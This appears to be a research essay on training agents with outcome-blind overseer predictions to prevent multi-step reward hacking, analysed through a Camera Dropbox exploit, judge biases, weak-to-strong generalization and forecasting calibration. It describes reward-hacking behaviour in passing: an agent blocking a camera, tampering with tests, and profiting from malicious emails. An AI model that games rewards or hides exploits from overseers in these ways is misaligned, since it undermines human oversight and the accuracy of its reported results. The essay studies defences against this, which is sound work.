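When the agent that makes money by emailing malicious software opens a large batch of email accounts, the overseer sees little point in them and gives the project a 10% chance of success. Two weeks later, money is coming in, and the overseer raises the estimate to 80% without knowing where the money comes from. Using the later estimate as the training target for the earlier step teaches the foresight model that opening accounts in bulk is very useful. Premise 4 fails here because the overseer made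 the second prediction after part of the payoff had arrived.

A small $k$ doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer trains each score only on the prediction one step later. If they then replace those predictions with the model's updated scores and train again, the effect of a late surprise will move back one step per pass, as in value iteration.

Later predictions can also correct mistakes, but they only fix exploits that somebody notices. If the overseer discovers the malicious emails, for example, the estimate falls, and the early score falls with it.

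The procedure that Byrnes describes allows temporal-difference updates to the agent, but only over the sealed period of thinking since the agent completed its previous step. This suggests a boundary that would also work for a foresight model. A developer could train the model to match the verdict an overseer reaches after studying a proposal for a day, instead of the overseer's first impression. The overseer would have more time to think but would see no outcomes, so premise 4 would still hold. This claim also rests on reasoning rather than experiment, since neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath trained early predictions on later ones.

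### Overseers who remember earlier runs

An overseer who never sees how the current episode ends may still remember how earlier ones did. Suppose the overseer in Camera Dropbox sees final scores and gives this track record a weight $w$ in each judgment. If a share $q$ of the episodes that start towards the camera end in the exploit, approval for that start becomes

$$0.89+w\,q\,(1.76-0.89)=0.89+0.87\,wq.$$

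This exceeds the 0.91 for the intended route once $wq$ is above about 0.023. If half of those episodes end in the exploit, a weight of 5% is enough. The threshold is low because the overseer initially saw little difference between the two moves. An overseer who strongly disliked the set-up action would need much more evidence to change their mind.

Overseers may not realise they are using outcomes. "This sort of thing has worked before" is an ordinary reason to approve of a plan, and people would judge badly without it. Suppose an agent defends a computer network, and the alarms stop after the agent changes a setting. The change may have stopped the attacks, or it may have disabled the alarms. An overseer who remembers only that the alarms stopped will approve of similar changes in future.

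The four-premise argument weakens as the overseer learns more about how the agent's earlier runs ended, and it fails if the overseer approves of actions simply because they scored well. The overseer's experience from elsewhere is less of a concern, because this agent's training didn't search for ways to produce those results. Developers could hide the final scores from the people who judge actions, but those people would then learn less from honest failures.

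AI overseers can retain outcomes in their weights. In the discussion under the January post by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader proposed letting a weaker, trusted model decide what to do with a stronger model's advice and learn which ideas work. The reply was that a weaker model trained to solve the task would learn to accept the advice every time, and would stop constraining the stronger model. Another participant thought a little training would leave the weaker model motivated partly by its original values and partly by long-term reward, with no guarantee about what it would do, but nobody in the exchange had an experiment to settle the matter.

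### Judges built on models that learned from outcomes

An existing language model prompted to act as the judge may have been trained on outcomes earlier, even if it never sees how the agent's episodes end. In the test-driven development task, Farquhar and colleagues used the same public version of Gemini as both the judge and the starting point for the agent. They prompted the judge to score each test case on whether the input was valid and the expected output correct. But Google had already tuned this model heavily for coding, including with reinforcement learning, so the results of earlier coding attempts had probably influenced how it judged code.

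Earlier training may have rewarded exploits. According to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model with 35 billion parameters, selecting training examples by reward or pass rate can turn exploits into positive examples. Its developers audited 4,352 recorded attempts and confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from repeated runs of a single task. That is less than 0.1% of the attempts, but if a filter kept one attempt in ten, including all four hacks, they would make up about 0.9% of the selected examples. The developers therefore use the same safeguards for data selection as for reinforcement learning, including isolated workspaces and audits of what the agent did.

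The audit concerned an agent, so applying the lesson to judges is an inference. A judge whose base model learned from such examples might treat a familiar exploit as a sensible step and approve of the actions that set it up, even though the human overseer never foresaw it. This possibility weakens premise 4. The risk is probably greatest for exploits that recur across many tasks, such as tampering with tests, and smaller for those that depend on the details of a new environment.

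The prompt can limit how much a judge relies on knowledge about which strategies earn high scores. That knowledge helps in estimating the chance of a high score but is of little use in deciding whether a test case is valid and correct. Farquhar and colleagues asked a narrow question of the second kind, and their MONA agent didn't learn the multi-step hack. Longer tasks need broader questions, because the judge has to estimate whether a step will still be useful fifty steps later.

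## What a model learns by imitating an overseer's predictions

A developer who wants the overseer's answers to such broad questions can transfer them into a foresight model in five steps:

1. The developer samples states from the agent's episodes, with several actions the agent might take in each.
2. The overseer estimates how useful each action will be, before anyone carries it out.
3. The developer fits the model to these estimates.
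4. The developer freezes the model, so that its scores don't change while the agent trains.
5. The agent trains on the model's scores, one step at a time.

In the second step, the overseer can rate actions that the agent never takes, including some nobody would want to try. Outcome records contain nothing about those actions.

The developer has to sample states without regard to how the episodes ended. The states still reflect the results of earlier steps, but those results only affect which questions the overseer answers.

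The developer should also hold back some of the overseer's estimates and test the fitted model against them. This test measures how closely the model imitates the overseer, not whether the overseer is right. The developer has to use the same held-back estimates, not outcomes, to decide when to stop training or which of several models to keep.

### Training a model or prompting one

Prompting a language model, as Farquhar and colleagues did in both of their language-model tasks, takes little work because it skips the first three steps. A language model can also usually give a sensible answer about a situation that no overseer has rated. But it imitates the overseer only as well as the prompt describes them.

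A model trained on a person's estimates can learn standards that the person never put into words. For example, an experienced programmer might distrust large changes late in a project without ever stating this as a rule. A prompted model's estimates may not reflect that distrust, and the developer can find out only by comparing them with some of the programmer's own. So prompting may greatly reduce the number of overseer predictions required, but some are still needed.

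Developers can also fine-tune a pretrained language model on the overseer's estimates. This probably gives the best imitation for a given number of labels, but the model keeps what it learned in pretraining, including things the overseer doesn't know.

### How the loss combines different opinions

Overseers often disagree. The loss function, which is the measure of error that training minimizes, determines what the model learns from their disagreement. Suppose $n$ overseers give the same action the estimates $p_1,\dots,p_n$. With squared error, the best score $f$ is their mean:

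$$\frac{d}{df}\sum_{j}(f-p_j)^2=2\sum_{j}(f-p_j)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}p_j$$

With absolute error, the best score is the median of the estimates. Raising the score slightly moves it closer to every estimate above it and further from every estimate below it, so the total error is smallest when equal numbers of estimates lie on each side.

The choice can decide whether an exploit gets through. Suppose four of five overseers in Camera Dropbox have only the intended solution in mind and value the first move towards blocking the camera at 0.89. The fifth has noticed the exploit and would answer 1.76 if asked about measured reward, but −0.24 if asked about the reward the designers intended. The latter is −0.24 because the exploit returns −0.25 under the intended reward, and the first move accounts for −0.01 of that.

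| Fifth overseer's estimate | Score with squared error (mean) | Score with absolute error (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 (hasn't noticed the exploit) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1.76 (measured reward) | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| −0.24 (intended reward) | 0.66 | 0.89 |

If all five overseers value the first move of the intended route at 0.91, then under squared error one honest answer about measured reward is enough to send the agent towards the camera. Absolute error ignores this answer, but also the warning in the last row. Ignoring the warning does no harm here because 0.89 is already below 0.91, but it would matter if the other four overseers valued the set-up action above the alternatives.

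Developers can instead ask which of two actions is better, which people often find easier than giving a number. The usual way to fit such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of preferring action $a$ to action $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(a)-f(b))}}.$$

The fitted difference between the two moves' scores is then the logarithm of the odds that an overseer prefers one to the other. If four overseers prefer the intended move and one prefers the move towards the camera, the intended move scores higher by $\ln 4\approx1.39$. Each overseer's preference counts equally, however large a payoff they foresee.

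Pairwise comparison therefore recovers a ranking but not the size of the differences. If all five overseers prefer the intended move, the best-fitting gap is infinite, even though they think the moves differ by only 0.02. The MONA objective requires adding the fitted score to an immediate reward measured on another scale, which is unsafe when the gaps are unreliable. A ranking is enough when one score covers both the immediate reward and the approval, because a short-sighted agent only has to pick the highest-scoring action.

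### Shared bias and individual noise

Overseers can be wrong together or separately, and imitation treats these errors very differently. Overseer $j$'s estimate for action $i$ is

$$p_{ij}=v_i+b_i+e_{ij}$$

where $v_i$ is the action's true value, $b_i$ is an error that all the overseers share and $e_{ij}$ is noise peculiar to one overseer on one occasion.

Suppose a coding agent proposes to reorganize a program before adding a feature. The true value of doing this is 0.60, but the plan is neatly written, so everyone overrates it by 0.10.

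| Overseer | True value | Shared bias | Individual noise | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

The individual overseers are wrong by 0.15 on average. A model trained with squared error gives the action 0.71, so it is wrong by 0.11, and nearly all of that is the bias. If the noise is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the average is

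$$b_i^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

More overseers shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged.

Few developers would pay for five opinions on every action. Most would instead rely on the foresight model to average over similar actions, which works only if it doesn't memorize individual labels. Asking one language model for five estimates is a poor substitute for asking five people, because averaging its answers removes some random variation but not the model's bias.

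Noise in the approval mostly makes an agent less competent. Farquhar and colleagues added varying amounts of noise to the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox. As the noise increased, the fully short-sighted agent behaved as intended less consistently, and agents had to optimize over more steps to do well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a planning distance at which the agent performed well without using the exploit. This is encouraging, but a shared bias could favour each move of an exploit in turn, which random noise has no tendency to do.

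### When a model of a judge beats the judge

Psychologists have studied this kind of imitation for decades as judgmental bootstrapping, which means replacing a judge with a statistical model of the judge's own decisions. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) analysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients. Each had rated 861 patients using 11 scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted the ratings from the scores. He used the patients' diagnoses only to measure accuracy, not to fit the equations.

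The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had a correlation of 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built each model from a seventh of the cases and tested it on the remaining patients, the model was more accurate than the psychologist in 79% of the comparisons.

An identity called the lens model equation shows where the improvement came from. It splits a judge's accuracy $r_a$ into two parts:

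$$r_a=G R_e R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$R_s$ measures how well a linear model reproduces the judge's ratings, and $R_e$ measures how well a second linear model reproduces the truth. $G$ is the correlation between the two models' predictions, and $C$ is the correlation between what they leave unexplained. The accuracy of the model of the judge is $GR_e$, because the model applies its weights with perfect consistency.

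For Goldberg's typical psychologist, $G=0.68$, $R_e=0.46$, $R_s=0.77$ and $C=0.08$. The linear model's perfect consistency added about 0.072 to the correlation, but the model lost about 0.046 that came from skills it couldn't represent, so the net gain was only about 0.03. A neural network might keep more of the skill, but it could also reproduce more of the noise.

Modelling the typical psychologist closed only about a sixth of the gap in accuracy between that psychologist and an equation fitted directly to the diagnoses, which reached 0.46 on the same patients. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings reached 0.35, better than modelling one of them. A model of that average scored slightly lower, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. Goldberg quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a simulation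 of them will reproduce those misconceptions.

Later reviews found similar gains in many other tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 task environments in 78 papers. The judges' average correlation with the truth was 0.55, and the estimate for models of the judges was 0.64. The model estimate didn't come from tests on new cases, so it may be too high. The published version (2008) covers 249 environments from 86 papers.

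The advantage was smaller when the judges had more expertise, which matters because developers would presumably choose expert overseers. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered 52 tasks and left out studies in which judges received feedback. Models did better than the judges in 42 of the tasks and improved the correlation by 0.07 on average. The average gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the interval for experts includes zero. A model that imitates a careful expert may therefore not be more accurate than the expert.

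The gains may instead come largely from the models' simple form, and little from the judges' weights. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that even linear models with random weights could beat real judges when each piece of evidence was coded to point in the right direction. A foresight model built from a large neural network wouldn't have the advantage of a simple form. The bootstrapping studies give good reason to expect imitation to remove inconsistency, but weaker reason to expect a complex imitator to beat its overseer.

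### Bail decisions and the errors that remain

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares imitation with learning from outcomes on a much larger scale, using bail decisions. Judges decide whether to jail a defendant before trial partly by predicting what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg and colleagues trained one model to predict defendants' behaviour and another to predict the judges' decisions. In one simulation, using the model trained on outcomes could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

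The model of the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, apparently because their departures from their usual practice added more noise than insight. But it did worse than the model trained on outcomes, because it repeated the judges' systematic mistakes.

The comparison is difficult because outcomes exist only for defendants whom a judge released. Judges may also care about things the outcome measure leaves out, such as racial inequity or the difference between violent and minor crimes. A model of their decisions learns some of those concerns, which a model trained on a crime measure misses. A developer faces the same trade-off when choosing between overseer predictions and measured reward.

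Averaging over judges can also discard real skill. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that a small fraction of judges outperformed an algorithm in pretrial decisions, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Ideally, a developer would imitate only the best overseers, but identifying them usually requires knowing outcomes. Goldberg tried using a psychologist's consistency and agreement with the group instead, but neither reliably identified the best psychologist.

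### Students that outperform their teachers

Machine-learning researchers call a related effect weak-to-strong generalization. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a capable student model learns from labels produced by a weaker teacher. The hope is that the student will outperform the teacher by using knowledge it already has. In the outcome-blind method, the overseer is the teacher and the foresight model is the student.

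Moses Charikar and colleagues explained part of this effect mathematically in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). Let $t$ be the truth, $w$ the weak teacher's labels and $g$ the student's predictions after training with squared error. Their first theorem gives

$$\mathbb{E}(g-t)^2\le\mathbb{E}(w-t)^2-\mathbb{E}(g-w)^2.$$

The last term, the misfit, measures how far the student is from its teacher's labels. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least this amount. The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth, and that it can also learn the average of any two functions it can learn. The trained student is then the closest point to the teacher within a convex set that contains the truth, and the inequality follows from the geometry of such sets.

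For example, suppose two actions are both worth 0.60, and the overseer gives one 0.90 and the other 0.50. A student that can't tell them apart gives both the average, 0.70. The overseer's mean squared error is

$$\frac{0.30^2+0.10^2}{2}=0.05.$$

The student's error is $0.10^2=0.01$, and the misfit is $0.20^2=0.04$, which equals the difference between the overseer's error and the student's. A more flexible student that could tell the actions apart would copy the overseer's 0.90 and 0.50 and be no more accurate than the overseer. Both students keep the overseer's average overestimate of 0.10, which is the bias the simpler student can represent.

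The second theorem relaxes the assumption that the student can represent the truth and allows for a limited number of labels. Each change adds an error term, and these terms shrink as the student becomes more expressive and the sample grows. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to a wider family of losses and covers classification, where the misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

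*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the student's classification error, supported by experiments with language models and small neural networks. The main limits come from the teacher, which has to generalize well and give reasonably accurate probabilities, and from the training objective, because a student trained for too long can overfit the teacher's labels.

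This creates a problem for outcome-blind training, because some of the overseer's errors make the method safe. In Camera Dropbox, the overseer gives the move towards the camera 0.89, which is 0.87 too low as a forecast of measured reward if the agent completes the exploit. A student that corrected this forecast would teach the agent to block the camera. The developer wants the student to correct the overseer's careless mistakes but copy its ignorance of the exploit.

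Whether a capable student corrects an error it should have copied depends partly on what it already knows. A student that understands the designers' intentions may improve on the overseer by rating the exploit lower, while one that is better at predicting high scores may rate it higher. Stopping training early helps a student ignore the overseer's mistakes, but it also leaves more room for either change in rating. The theorems concern errors averaged over many cases, so they don't predict how a student will treat a rare exploit that the overseer missed.

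### The human simulator as a target

The same ambiguity appears in research on eliciting latent knowledge, which looks for ways to make an AI system report what it knows. In a 2021 report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system guarding a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show, and a second component, the reporter, answers questions about what is really happening. Humans train the reporter on questions they can answer themselves. But a thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be in place after it is stolen.

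The researchers want the reporter to become a direct translator, reporting the system's information about the diamond. They fear that it will instead become a human simulator, predicting what a person watching the video would believe and giving that answer. Both give the same answers whenever the humans are right, so training on those cases can't distinguish between them.

Training an outcome-blind foresight model is meant to produce a human simulator. A model that values the move towards the camera at 0.89 is simulating the overseer, while one that values it at 1.76 is giving its own forecast of the measured reward. Both models could fit the training data if the data contained only actions whose consequences the overseer predicted correctly.

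A developer could try to distinguish them with actions that the overseer is known to misjudge. For example, one team could build puzzles with hidden exploits and ask overseers who don't know about the exploits to rate the actions that set them up. A faithful foresight model should reproduce those ratings, even if it can find the exploits. This test uses no results from the agent's own training, but passing it wouldn't guarantee that the model simulates the overseer in more complicated situations.

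In the diamond example, the simulated person watches the result, but the foresight model should simulate an overseer who sees only the situation and the proposed action.

### Actions that no overseer has rated

An agent in training eventually proposes actions unlike any in the overseer's sample, and the frozen model still scores them. The scores depend on which features of the rated actions the model learned to associate with high estimates. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer might approve many pushes that bring a box down to the bottom row, because the hole is there. A model could learn to give high scores to any push that leaves a box in the bottom row, including one that moves it to the other end of the row, in front of the camera.

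The overseer never expressed this opinion, and hiding outcomes doesn't prevent the mistake. The scores of the two first moves differ by only 0.02, so an error slightly larger than that in favour of the camera is enough to reverse the agent's choice. Larger differences leave more room for error, but developers can't assume that the scores will differ widely when a choice is dangerous.

A prompted language model is less likely to make such a crude mistake, since it has more general knowledge about what people want, but it can make a subtler one by filling the gap with its own forecast. In either case, the developer can't tell from the score alone whether the overseer would agree.

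Sometimes the overseer has no settled opinion to imitate. An overseer who glances at an unfamiliar plan may rate it 0.3, then 0.7 after studying it for an hour. Whoever collects the training data therefore has to specify how long the overseer considers each action and what help they have. Otherwise, the model will learn a mixture of first impressions and careful judgments.

The most direct remedy is to send unfamiliar actions back to the overseer. A developer could train several models on the same estimates and ask the overseer for a new estimate wherever the models' scores differ widely. This would catch many gaps in the data but miss those where all the models make the same mistake, so the developer should also send the overseer a random sample of the agent's current proposals. Until the overseer has rated an unfamiliar action, the developer can give it a low score, though this would discourage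 good ideas as well as bad ones.

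## Calibration when no outcomes are seen

Sending unfamiliar actions back to the overseer keeps a foresight model close to the overseer's predictions, but it can't show whether those predictions are right. Suppose the model imitates the overseer perfectly, scoring a plan 0.8 whenever the overseer gives it an 80% chance of success. If only 60% of those plans succeed, the scores are calibrated to the overseer's predictions but overstate the actual success rate by 20 percentage points.

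The cost of this error is easy to calculate. Let $p$ now stand for the true probability of success and $f$ for the forecast, and let $y$ be 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}(f-y)^2=p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=p(1-p)+(f-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ comes from chance, so even a perfect forecaster incurs it. With $p=0.6$, it is 0.24. The forecast of 0.8 adds 0.04, for a total of 0.28. Someone who said 50% about every plan would do better, at 0.25.

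Good calibration doesn't make a forecaster useful, however. An overseer who knows that 60% of plans succeed, and therefore gives every plan 0.6, is perfectly calibrated and gives the agent nothing to learn from. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that calibration can reward this kind of guessing over real attempts to forecast. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore uses a decomposition of the average squared error, or Brier score, that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

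$$\text{Brier score}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely successes from likely failures. Uncertainty depends only on how often plans succeed overall. Suppose a second overseer sorts the plans into two equal groups and gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, when their success rates are 0.9 and 0.3. This overseer is miscalibrated but scores 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16, which is much better than the calibrated overseer's 0.24.

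### Why averaging makes forecasts too cautious

Even if every overseer is calibrated, a model that imitates their average may not be. Suppose a plan is as likely to succeed as to fail, and two overseers each notice a different clue about it. Each clue points the right way 70% of the time, independently of the other. An overseer with an encouraging clue says 0.7, one with a discouraging clue says 0.3, and both are calibrated. When both say 0.7, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

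$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}=\frac{49}{9},\qquad\frac{49}{49+9}\approx0.845$$

A model trained on both sets of estimates with squared error learns their mean, so it says 0.7.

| Overseers' estimates | Share of plans | Model's score | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 29% | 0.7 | 0.845 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 42% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 29% | 0.3 | 0.155 |

The model is underconfident because its scores are too close to 0.5 whenever the overseers agree. It is still more accurate than either overseer alone, with an expected squared error of 0.193 compared with 0.210. Somebody who combined the clues correctly would have an expected squared error of 0.181.

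Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that averaging calibrated forecasts causes this problem in general. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, describes their remedy, which applies the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution to the average to push it away from 0.5. With both parameters set to 3, the function turns 0.7 into about 0.84. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method from yes-or-no events to forecasts of quantities, which would suit a foresight model that predicts returns. Developers would normally need some outcomes to choose the parameters.

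The right correction depends on how much the overseers' evidence overlaps. If both noticed the same clue, their agreement adds nothing and 0.7 is correct. Their rate of disagreement helps to settle this without outcomes. If each is right 70% of the time and they disagree about a share $d$ of plans, then they are right in

$$\frac{0.7-d/2}{1-d}$$

of the cases where they agree. This gives 0.7 when they never disagree and 0.845 when they disagree about 42% of plans. But the calculation takes the 70% for granted, and nobody can check that figure without outcomes.

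### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest score introduces an error in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent can take any of ten actions, each worth exactly 0.5, and the foresight model scores them with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 0.65, because the top-scoring action is usually one the model overrated by chance. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased.

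The curse weakens as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, give figures for a choice between three options, in units of the noise's standard deviation:

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of a simulation error, the original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1. The curse is therefore more persistent than the 2006 figures suggested.

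Imitation reduces the curse to the extent that it averages out noise. Averaging five independent estimates cuts the noise from 0.1 to about 0.045, which lowers the top score among the ten equal actions to about 0.57. Averaging doesn't remove bias that the overseers share, so the top score will still tend to go to an action they all overrate.

Freezing the model can make the remaining errors more harmful. If a person rates an action afresh each time the agent tries it, the agent learns from the average, so a rating that is too high by chance matters less as others come in. A frozen model repeats the same error, so the agent can settle on the action the model overrates most. Training may also search far more than ten actions. With the same noise, the top score would average about 0.75 among a hundred equally good actions and 0.82 among a thousand.

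The standard remedy is to shrink each score towards a typical value. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's, says that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis to do this. In the simplest case, the adjusted score is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(f-m)$$

where $m$ is the average value of the available actions, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of their true values and $\sigma$ is that of the noise. If $m=0.5$ and $\tau=\sigma=0.1$, a score of 0.65 becomes 0.575.

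Shrinking changes the agent's choice only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose an unfamiliar action scores 0.70 with noise of 0.2 and a familiar one scores 0.62 with noise of 0.05. The adjusted scores are 0.54 and 0.596, so the agent chooses the familiar action. Developers can estimate the noise without outcomes by collecting several independent opinions on the same action. This method can't separate shared bias from real differences in value, because both spread out the scores.

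### What training on outcomes buys

Forecasting questions about world events provide the best measurements of what training on outcomes adds, because each question eventually has a recorded answer. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the open language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news articles. The model read only articles published before a cut-off date and gave a probability. A separate model looked up what had happened, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability Qwen had given the actual outcome. The tests used 500 later questions of the same kind and 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

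In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained another open model on 2,113 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searched for its own evidence, with the market price hidden. Both teams measured expected calibration error by grouping forecasts with similar stated probabilities and averaging the gap between those probabilities and how often the events happened.

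| Test | Calibration error before training | Calibration error after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, Metaculus | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Turtel and colleagues, generated questions | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.243 | 0.198 |
| Afifi and colleagues, Polymarket | 0.185 | 0.128 | – | 0.254 |

Outcomes clearly improved calibration in all three tests. But when Turtel and colleagues took the median of seven answers from the untrained model, its calibration error on Metaculus questions was 0.229, slightly worse than for a single answer. A much larger untrained model had an error of 0.191.

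The Polymarket result also shows that better calibration can do little for overall accuracy. The trained model scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.254 to 0.256, but a forecaster who always said 50% would have done better than both, at 0.25. The market price scored 0.189. When Afifi and colleagues gave the models the market price, their scores fell to between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market. In a separate run with the price visible, the calibration error before training was 0.099, already lower than the 0.128 that outcome training achieved without the price. Seeing good human forecasts therefore helped these models more than training on outcomes did, but few overseers will be as accurate as a busy market.

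Outcomes can also improve resolution, and this may be their larger benefit. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a model estimated the probability that computer programs would give the right output on at least two of eight test points. The researchers refitted the model to the results over twelve rounds of 1,920 claims each. Its reliability error fell from 0.0064 to 0.0039, and its resolution rose from 0.051 to 0.101. The higher resolution improved the Brier score about twenty times as much as the better calibration did.

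### Human forecasts and outcomes as labels

A single outcome is a very noisy label. For events with a true probability of 0.6, the average of $n$ outcomes has an expected squared error of $0.24/n$. An overseer who always says 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04, so a developer needs more than six outcomes from similar events to do better. If the overseer is wrong by only 0.05, the developer needs more than 96. Human forecasts also have faults. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that market prices can contain herding and traders' mistakes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model trained only on market predictions will struggle to surpass the market.

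*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) compared the two kinds of label in a simulation. It used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. One group of runs rewarded a small language model for coming close to the answer. Another rewarded it for coming close to a random outcome, which was 100 with that chance and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the model gave the right answer about 75% of the time in the first group and 65% in the second. A model rewarded only for correct formatting, with no information about the answers, reached about 67.5%, slightly better than the model trained on random outcomes.

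Levy's experiments with real events gave a similar result. Models trained on Polymarket prices made predictions closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, while models trained on the outcomes of other questions learned to answer 50% every time. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because the two experiments used different questions and sources of information, and Levy judged the price-trained models by their agreement with the market.

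The training algorithm also had a flaw. It compared several answers to each question and divided their rewards by the rewards' standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can change the probability that training favours. For a yes-or-no event with a true probability of 0.7, the paper's formula implies that training pushes a model whose answers cluster around 0.7 towards about 0.845. Levy added a note in October 2026 saying that the flaw weakens the outcome-based results. But the flaw would normally make such forecasts too extreme, so it may not explain why the forecasts from Levy's models moved to 50%.

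Outcome training can work when developers control the noise. Ye and colleagues left out the division and reduced the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on questions that often had more than two possible answers. Their model got better at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.190 on yes-or-no questions for an ensemble of seven trained models. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) estimated the chance of winning at different moments of American football games. Rewarding a model for the results of single games failed, but rewarding it for matching how often teams in similar positions had won made a small model as well calibrated as the betting market.

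None of these experiments trained the same model twice on the same real questions, once with human forecasts and once with outcomes. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes data that would allow this, because each question comes with several people's forecasts and the result. Even then, the comparison would cover only events that the model couldn't influence. In Camera Dropbox, where the model can influence the outcome, correcting the forecast with outcomes would raise its rating of the exploit.

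### Checking forecasts against each other

Forecasts can contradict one another, and developers can find the contradictions without knowing what happened. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested language models on ten logical rules. If $F(P)$ is the forecast for an event $P$, two of the rules are

$$F(P)+F(\text{not }P)=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad F(P)\,F(Q\mid P)=F(P\text{ and }Q).$$

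Suppose a foresight model predicts that a coding agent's reorganization of a program has a 0.8 chance of working, and that the new feature has a 0.5 chance of being finished if the reorganization works. The model should then predict a 0.4 chance that both happen. If it predicts 0.6, at least one of the three forecasts is wrong.

Paleka and colleagues measured each contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event and its negation, this is

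$$-2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{F(P)\,(1-F(\text{not }P))}+\sqrt{(1-F(P))\,F(\text{not }P)}\Big).$$

The threshold for failing a check was a profit of about 0.01, which is the profit from forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the questions.

The conditional rule was a good guide to accuracy. Across forecasters, violations of the rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so it was no guide to accuracy on the second set. Paleka and colleagues tested a limited range of models, and some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

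A forecaster can pass the checks and still be wrong. Someone who gives 0.8 to success and 0.2 to failure satisfies the negation rule even if the true chance of success is 0.6. Always saying 50% satisfies several rules but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer who has never thought of the exploit can also have consistent beliefs.

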